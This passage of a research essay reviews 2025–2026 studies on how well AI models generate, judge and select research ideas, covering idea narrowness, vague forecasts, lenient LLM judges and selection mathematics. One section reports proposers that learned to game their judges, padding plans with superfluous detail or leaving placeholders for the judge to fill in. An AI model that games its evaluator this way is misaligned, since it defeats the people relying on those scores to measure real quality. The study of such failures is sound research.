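GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 140 experiments, of which 84 (60%) were unusual. If each experiment independently had a 60% chance of being unusual, 99% of their lists would contain at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 135, of which 17 (13%) were unusual, so by the same calculation about half of their lists would contain none. Choosing better from their own lists could therefore help the two OpenAI models more, while the Claude models more often needed other ideas. Unusual experiments aren't always better, though, and the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more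 often for the Claude models' experiments.

### Connecting papers and staying close to them

Larger studies mostly concern generating ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified, for each one, four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea, and another model sorted the human and AI ideas by type.

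Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of human ideas. The models' methods also relied much more on combining existing approaches (23% to 39%, compared with 5%). For example, a model shown one paper on filtering training data and another on scoring written answers might propose a single framework for both. People more often changed one specific thing. About 9% of human ideas replaced a component of an existing method, compared with 1% of ideas from the two models examined most closely.

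The task may have encouraged this, because the prompt asked the models to look for gaps across the papers. But Chen and colleagues saw the same preference when they tried other prompts. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers didn't reduce the preference, and letting two models reason for longer strengthened it, raising the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 50% to 71% for one model and from 52% to 59% for the other.

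An evaluator who rated the ideas one by one could easily miss this narrowness. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were slightly more specific than the human ones and used less stock phrasing, but 35% of them would have needed a different type of motivation for the set to match the human mix.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in 219,655 ideas from 12 fields of science. Agents started from five related papers, could look up others, and were told to propose something novel. The researchers measured how much ideas differed in meaning by cosine distance, which is 0 when a model's vectors for two texts point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. AI ideas in the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than later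 human papers that cited at least one of them were (0.410).

The difference in distance from the starting papers is weaker evidence than it looks. A human-written paper can cite one of the five starting papers in passing and be about something else, which would make the human work seem further from them. Most of the models were also small, though GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern.

Both studies compare individual models with research communities. The human papers come from thousands of people with different training and equipment, and a single person who wrote several thousand proposals would probably repeat some favorite approaches too. The comparison is most relevant to a company that runs many copies of one model in place of a varied group of researchers.

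Other evidence suggests that models' ideas don't always lack variety. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the scientific puzzles behind recent preprints. Models without extended reasoning produced hypotheses that were very similar to one another, but reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors' own. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning made ideas more alike, but the two studies measured different things. A model that proposes connecting many different pairs of topics would produce ideas that vary in meaning but are all of the same type.

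Bao and colleagues did find that all the models neglected null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that new street lamps make no difference to burglaries. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so even less often. When the authors proposed one, there was a 91% chance that no model did. Such hypotheses are rare enough that leaving them out hardly changes the average quality of a list. Still, a null result can save other researchers years of work on an effect that doesn't exist.

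### From a topic to a concrete approach

The agents in *IdeaTaste* started from a research area or a topic and had more trouble with concrete approaches than with finding directions. *IdeaTaste* compared their proposals with papers published in 2026 and used how well those papers matched one another as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for citing the same literature but only 18% for proposing the same ideas.

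In machine learning systems, one of the four areas covered, 28% of the 2026 papers shared their problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared their approach. A DeepSeek model working from assigned topics proposed the same problem as 1.8% of the papers and the same approach as 0.1%. Much of the gap arises because only 300 proposals were compared with over 5,000 papers, but the scores stayed well below the human level even when the researchers generated as many proposals as there were papers. People writing in 2026 could also read each other's new work, while the agents' library ended in 2025.

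For example, some language models are divided into many parts called experts, and fetching the right experts from slow memory takes time. In a human-written paper, researchers retrained the component that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another proposal from the same AI model matched the human approach, so the AI could come up with that idea.

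*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a similar gap. When agents proposed ideas from the literature, they matched the human paper on 24% of the items about its research problem but only 5% of those about its method.

A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To check this, *IdeaTaste* had eleven reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower than the human ideas for presentation, but 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals that matched no human paper and 15 for those that did. So, in the reviewers' opinion, the unmatched proposals were mostly not good ideas that people had overlooked. But the reviewers suspected 86% of the AI proposals of being AI-written,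 which may have lowered their ratings. The comparison may also have favored the human ideas because they came from finished papers, and ideas that fail often never become papers.

Matching later papers isn't a good measure of quality either. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from reviewers.

### Forecasts that are too vague to miss

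A model can also improve its chances of a match by being vague. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, introduced IdeaForecastBench, which tests whether a model can predict what a field will work on. The model is given papers on a topic up to a certain date and writes five ranked ideas. GPT-4.1-mini then compares them with papers from roughly the next three months. The test covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 dates each, or 624 sets of forecasts.

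The table shows how four models did when they worked from a short summary of recent papers. The rank score is 1 divided by the position of the first idea that matched a later paper (1/3 if it was the third idea), or 0 if none matched. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the highest average score the same ideas could get in random order.

| Model | At least one match | Share of ideas matched | Rank score | Highest score in random order |
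|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 53% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 55% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 17% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, so it probably doesn't understand the future of machine learning better than GPT-4.1. But its forecasts were broader than GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1-mini rated the generality of a sample of forecasts from 0 to 12, without seeing which had come true. GPT-4.1's forecasts averaged 3.6, and those of the two Qwen2.5 models averaged about 6.5. Overall, the most specific forecasts matched a later paper 21% of the time, and the broadest 41%. A forecast that researchers will "improve the evaluation of language models" is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't tell anyone which experiment to run. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the Qwen2.5 models' lead came from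 breadth.

The rank scores give some evidence about how well the models choose among their ideas. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B ranked their matching ideas slightly earlier than a random order would, while the Qwen2.5 models showed no clear sign of doing so. The scoring may account for part of this small advantage, because when two ideas matched the same paper, only the higher-ranked one got credit. Also, the idea most likely to appear in a paper isn't necessarily the one most worth pursuing.

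### Judges that rarely reject anything

A system choosing among its own ideas sometimes has to reject all of them. Bao and colleagues had thousands of scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses, each based on a puzzle from the scientist's own paper, and compared their ratings with models' ratings. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores. The models rated nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 for any quality.

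When models scored hypotheses one at a time, they did little better than chance at predicting which of two a scientist would find more novel, partly because they often gave both nearly the same score. When they compared the two directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time. A forced choice can therefore hide a failure to reject weak ideas, since a model that would approve both options still has to pick one. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed the models' choices.

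Two models that judged both the AI hypotheses and the authors' own rated the AI ones as more novel, by 7.3 to 6.2 and by 6.7 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. If this preference is mistaken, a system that judges its own work would overestimate how original that work is. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them, so their ratings can't show whether the preference is mistaken.

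*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no sign that models are especially optimistic about their own ideas. Five models predicted how much various ideas, including their own, would improve a score. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, a model's forecast for its own idea was on average only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models' forecasts for it. This comparison wouldn't detect a preference for AI-written ideas that all five models shared, so both findings could be true.

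The best of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half the variation in the results, and two others explained very little. Predictions of this quality can help decide which experiments to run first, but they will often favor the wrong one.

Training can improve a model's judgment. After Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, its choice of the more novel hypothesis matched a biologist's 69% of the time.

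### When someone carries out the idea

People also misjudge research ideas before anyone has tried them. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and could change experimental details but not the central method. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

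| Average rating (1 to 10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or actual effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every measure. The human ideas ended up with higher ratings, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the AI ideas had been overrated, but it doesn't show that they were worse. The AI ideas also came from a model that is now old, and all of them were about ways of prompting language models.

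Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. When they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a simple alternative. Some AI proposals promised studies with native speakers or outside experts, which impressed reviewers but cost too much to carry out. Leaving out the six ideas affected by this did not change the conclusion.

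For individual projects, too, the early ratings mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A forced-choice test that paired AI ideas with human ones and took its answers from the early ratings would usually have marked the AI idea as correct. A system could have scored well on that test by repeating the reviewers' mistaken judgment that the AI ideas would work better.

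## Generating many options and choosing among them

A system that chooses well could write a hundred research ideas and propose the best one. If this works, the difference between choosing and proposing hardly matters, because a language model can easily write extra ideas. A forced-choice score would then be a fair guide to both abilities.

The argument is partly right, since a good judge can make up for a mediocre writer. How much the judge can help depends on how much worse the writer's ideas are.

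### How much a judge adds

Suppose the quality of a system's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and we measure it in standard deviations from the system's average. The system scores each idea, and the scores also follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of *r* with quality. The scores are unrelated to quality if *r* is 0 and rank the ideas perfectly if *r* is 1.

In a forced choice between two of these ideas, the system is right when the better idea also has the higher score. The difference in quality and the difference in score again follow normal distributions and have the same correlation, *r*. The probability that the two differences point the same way, which is the system's accuracy *a*, is

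*a* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

Rearranging gives *r* = sin(π(*a* − 1/2)), so an accuracy of 60% means that *r* is about 0.31.

Now suppose the system writes *n* ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *m*(*n*) be the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.16 for five. The winning score will on average be *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean score. Part of that lead is luck, so the idea's quality will on average be only *r* times as far above the mean. The selection advantage is therefore

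*r* · *m*(*n*).

The table gives this advantage in standard deviations.

| Accuracy on two ideas | *r* | Best of 5 | Best of 15 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.16 | 1.74 | 2.51 |

The best model scores 60% on TASTE, and human experts score an estimated 77%. With five ideas to choose from, going from the model's accuracy to the experts' adds about half a standard deviation. This is slightly more than the gain of about 0.4 from keeping the model's accuracy and writing a hundred ideas instead of five.

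These values of *r* are rough, because TASTE's answers are imperfect. If the experts are equally good and make independent errors, as assumed earlier, their *r* with true quality is about 0.87 and the model's is about 0.36. But TASTE leaves out the closest pairs, which should be the hardest, so the true values of *r* may be lower.

### What a choice score leaves out

Suppose the system's ideas are on average one standard deviation worse than an expert's. The next table compares the idea the system keeps with the expert's average idea.

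| Accuracy on two ideas | Best of 5, relative to the expert's average | Ideas needed to match the expert's average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.64 | About 1,000 |
| 77% | −0.13 | 7 |
| 100% | +0.16 | 4 |

With a judge as good as the experts, a system needs only seven ideas to make up for a shortfall of one standard deviation. Generating a thousand ideas may be practical for a language model, so even the weaker judge could be good enough.

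If the system's ideas are two standard deviations worse than the expert's, a perfect judge needs 28 ideas, a 77% judge needs about 160, and a 60% judge needs roughly ten billion.

A forced-choice score can't show which of these cases applies. If every idea a system writes became worse by the same amount, its choices between them and its accuracy would stay the same. When the options are supplied, the quality of its own ideas doesn't affect the score. If a system with 77% accuracy writes five ideas and keeps the one it judges best, that idea would average 0.87 standard deviations above the expert's mean if the system writes as well as the expert, and 1.13 below if it writes two standard deviations worse.

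The comparison also favors the system because it leaves out that experts can choose among their own ideas too. An expert who writes five ideas and judges them with 77% accuracy picks one that is 0.87 standard deviations above their average. If a system's ideas are one standard deviation worse on average and it judges them with 60% accuracy, the one it picks from five is 1.5 standard deviations worse than the expert's pick.

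If a system's ideas have an average quality of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, the average quality of the idea it keeps is

*μ* + *r* · *m*(*n*) · *σ*.

Business researchers use a similar account of new products. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) explain that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average (*μ*) and how much they vary (*σ*). A forced-choice test gives information about *r* but not about *μ* or *σ*.

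Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's and people's ideas for cheap products aimed at college students. GPT-4's ideas were better on average, judging by whether customers said they would buy the product, and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Surveying customers is a fairly direct way to choose among product ideas, but researchers have no equivalent for experiments that nobody has run.

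### Choosing among similar ideas

The spread of a system's ideas matters more than the formula suggests, because *r* itself depends on it. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) treats a judge's score as true quality plus random error. If *ξ*² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality, then

*r* = 1/√(1 + *ξ*²).

Suppose a system scores 77% on supplied options whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, so *ξ*² is about 0.78. If its own ideas vary half as much in quality but its errors in judging them are just as large, *ξ*² quadruples to about 3.1 and *r* falls from 0.75 to 0.49. Its accuracy on pairs of its own ideas would then be about 66%. Choosing the best of five would gain it 0.29 standard deviations on the original scale, a third of the 0.87 that its score on supplied options implies.

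This could well happen in research, since Chen and colleagues found that language models produce a narrow range of ideas. Ideas that rest on the same mistaken assumption also tend to fail together, so a hundred of them may be no better than one.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that screening and refining ideas can improve the candidates but can't add variety that the original pool lacked. Generating more ideas can add some. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI-generated product ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas kept covering more of the possibilities and came close to the range of human ideas, though the AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored.

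Generating more ideas also helps less if a system tends to write its best idea first, as the agents in *rTaste* may have done. The right baseline for judging the system's choice is then its first idea, which may be better than its average one.

### One model that writes and chooses

The most direct test of the objection is to have one model write many options and pick one. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Research Preference Models* with an agent that works on machine learning problems. The agent normally writes one modification to its best solution so far, runs it and repeats. In the test, it wrote 15 modifications at each step, compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament and ran only the winner. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the modifications, so any improvement came from the choosing and not from a stronger model.

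Foster and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 tasks and repeated every task ten times. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent had achieved on a task and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain from ideal choices each method achieved.

| How the agent picks from the 15 modifications | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
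|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| By reading the plans and code | 0.711 | 42% |
| After short pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 | 100% |

The last method isn't practical, because Foster and colleagues counted only the winner's running time toward the 24 hours. When they chose by the hidden test scores instead, the result was 0.759. With that as the maximum, choosing by reading achieved 36% of the possible gain, and choosing by pilot experiments achieved 60%.

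For the pilot experiments, the agent ran cut-down versions of the modifications for about five minutes before choosing, and this time counted against its 24 hours. Foster and colleagues told the agent it had 45 minutes because it otherwise tended to stop too soon.

The results roughly fit the formula, in which a judge gets a share *r* of the gain from perfect choice. Foster and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier runs. It picked the more promising one 64.7% of the time by reading them and 78.5% after five minutes of pilot experiments. These accuracies correspond to *r* values of 0.44 and 0.78, close to the shares of 42% and 70% in the table. The match is partly luck, because the pairs came from different tasks, excluded near-ties and had a different judge.

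Foster and colleagues also found that runs with a higher average selection advantage tended to get better final scores (correlation 0.55). Both methods of choosing reached the random method's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. But the improvement is only just statistically significant. A run with either method would beat a run with random choice about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

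So the objection holds in practice. A model can do better research by choosing among its own options, without writing better ones. But even the ideal choices raised the score only from 0.684 to 0.748, about a fifth of the way to the best published results. To get further, the agent would probably need better modifications. It might also need a better search, since the modification with the highest current score isn't always the best one to build on.

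Three frontier models chose better when they relied on measured results. Foster and colleagues analyzed the models' written reasoning and found that judgments citing no earlier scores were right 65% of the time, while those citing at least five were right 81%. Judgments based on architectural design were right slightly less often than those that were not. A system choosing the first experiment of a new project has no earlier scores to cite.

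### When every idea gets a trial

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for judgment by running every idea that their software could turn into working code. Their agents worked on two problems, and each round of ideas drew on the results of earlier rounds.

The first problem was to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of performance as fast as possible. The starting recipe took 35.9 minutes. After ten rounds of 80 ideas each, Claude Opus 4.5's best recipe took 19.7 minutes. The best human recipe took 2.1 minutes. None of the 800 ideas came close to the human record, so choosing better among them would not have closed the gap. But the human record comes from a public competition, so a single researcher might not have matched it either.

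The second problem was to improve a small model's accuracy in mathematics, and the best idea raised it from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem reached 68.8%. The results on the two problems suggest that, even with nearly perfect choosing, how well a system does varies greatly from one problem to another.

On the first problem, GPT-5 did better when it wrote 240 ideas in three rounds, using the results of each round to write the next, than when it wrote 240 without feedback. Measuring results can therefore improve later proposals as well as identify the best current ones.

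### Training a proposer with a judge

Good judgment could also help in training. If a judge rewards a model for its better ideas, the model may learn to write better ones from the start, which would raise *μ* itself.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both abilities in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They defined a model's ability to judge as how often it correctly picks which of two papers will have more impact, measured by citations, and its ability to propose as the expected impact of the ideas it writes.

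The researchers first trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, where a pair counted as correct only if the model got it right in both orders. A second model then read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and training rewarded the second model for the ideas that won most often.

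After a 30-billion-parameter proposer was trained with rewards from a trained judge, its ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. With rewards from an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%. Training the judge greatly improved the judge's accuracy but added only 8.5 points to the proposer's win rate, so most of the proposer's gain over an even split did not require a trained judge.

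The evidence has a serious weakness, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Three language models judged which ideas were better, and nobody carried the ideas out. The proposer may have learned to write ideas that language models rate highly.

People's preferences can be quite different. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas from two PhD researchers and three language models, and trained a separate judge on each rater's ratings. The two researchers' judges predicted which of two ideas their researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time. The judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was right only 54% and 46% of the time for the same two researchers.

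Gu and colleagues then used each researcher's judge to train a proposer with only 8 billion parameters. The researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. If they had no real preference, there would still be about an 8% chance of their picking the proposer in 36 or more of the 60 comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the training worked. Still, even matching GPT-4.1 may be an achievement for a model that small.

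The best evidence from human readers comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. An unchanged copy of the same model judged the plans, but it also had a checklist drawn from the finished paper. Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 machine learning goals and preferred the trained model's 70% of the time.

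The proposer improved even though nobody had trained the judge, probably because the judge had information the proposer lacked. In a test with a smaller proposer, training raised the share of checklist items its plans satisfied from 12% to 30%. With only general guidelines in place of the checklists, the share rose to 21%, so about half the gain depended on knowledge from finished papers, and a laboratory working on a new question has no such paper to consult.

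### Proposals written to please the judge

A proposer trained for long enough may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the judge's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores no longer kept pace. The later plans also included superfluous details that may have been fooling the judge. Goel and colleagues therefore used the proposer from step 100. Even so, the experts found its plans more complicated than the untrained model's, and preferred them for feasibility only 36% of the time.

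*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a more blatant case. The judge had the abstract of a real paper on the same research question when it scored ideas. The proposer learned to leave placeholders in place of the idea, and the judge filled them in. To make such tricks less rewarding, Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the judge scored it, and they deducted points for faults such as repackaging existing work.

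Choosing the best of many ideas carries the same risk as training. The more ideas a system writes, the more likely one of them is to score well because of a flaw in the judge. The calculation with 1,000 ideas accounts for ordinary random error, but not for a judge that badly overrates one unusual kind of proposal.

Human ratings don't remove the problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that experts agreed on only 56% of rankings when judging ideas, compared with 66% and 72% for reviewers of complete papers at two machine learning conferences. It warns that a judge trained on any such signal inherits the signal's biases, and that the process becomes circular when the same group trains both the judge and the proposer.

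Training on actual results avoids relying on a biased judge but can still make a system worse at finding exceptional ideas. Si and colleagues trained a proposer by rewarding it for how well its ideas worked when run. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best idea in each round did not get steadily better. On the other problem, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

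In terms of the formula, training had raised *μ* and reduced *σ*. Suppose training raises the average idea by half a standard deviation but halves the spread. A system that can test only one idea then gains 0.5 on average. But a system that can test many does worse, because the expected best of a hundred ideas falls from 2.51 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.75.

### Advice from a trained chooser

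Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the 390 engineering questions in TASTE-BENCH, a benchmark built from points where agents' attempts took different directions. They then used the trained model's choices to advise another agent. During training, one copy of the model, the teacher, saw the right answer to each question and wrote out reasoning that led to it. A second copy, the student, learned to produce similar reasoning without seeing the answer.

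On questions from tasks outside its training, the student chose correctly in both presentation orders 47.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. When Pan and colleagues combined the two orders into a single choice for each question, training raised accuracy from 53% to 74%.

To test the student's advice, Pan and colleagues used 41 software tasks that the student had not seen in training, with 98 decision points in total. They wrote the student's choice at each point into a note, and an untrained copy of the model read the notes before attempting the task. The copy succeeded on 14.6% of the tasks without notes, 33.7% with the student's notes, and 39.0% with notes that always recommended the better direction. The student chose correctly at 77 of the 98 decision points, and its notes produced 78% of the improvement that the always-correct notes did.

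The result shows that good choices can be very useful to an agent, but the agent was still given the options. Every note described a situation, a direction to avoid and a direction to take, and both directions came from earlier attempts at exactly the same task. In one task, the agent had to make a program's tests work with several kinds of secure key storage. The direction to avoid was leaving an existing check unchanged, because it required a message that named one particular kind. The direction to take was rewording the check to fit all of them. An agent with this note doesn't have to discover that the check will cause trouble.

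Pan and colleagues did not test notes based on the untrained model's choices or on coin flips, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the student's judgment. An agent can learn from a note where an important decision lies and what the two main directions are, even if the note recommends the wrong one. The notes also came with a firm instruction to run tests before submitting, which may have helped on its own.

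The student never had to notice a decision point or think of a direction, and the agent doing the work had no extra training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model trained to choose becomes better at proposing. On a new project, the notes wouldn't exist until agents had made several attempts and someone had worked out where the good attempts and the bad ones began to differ.
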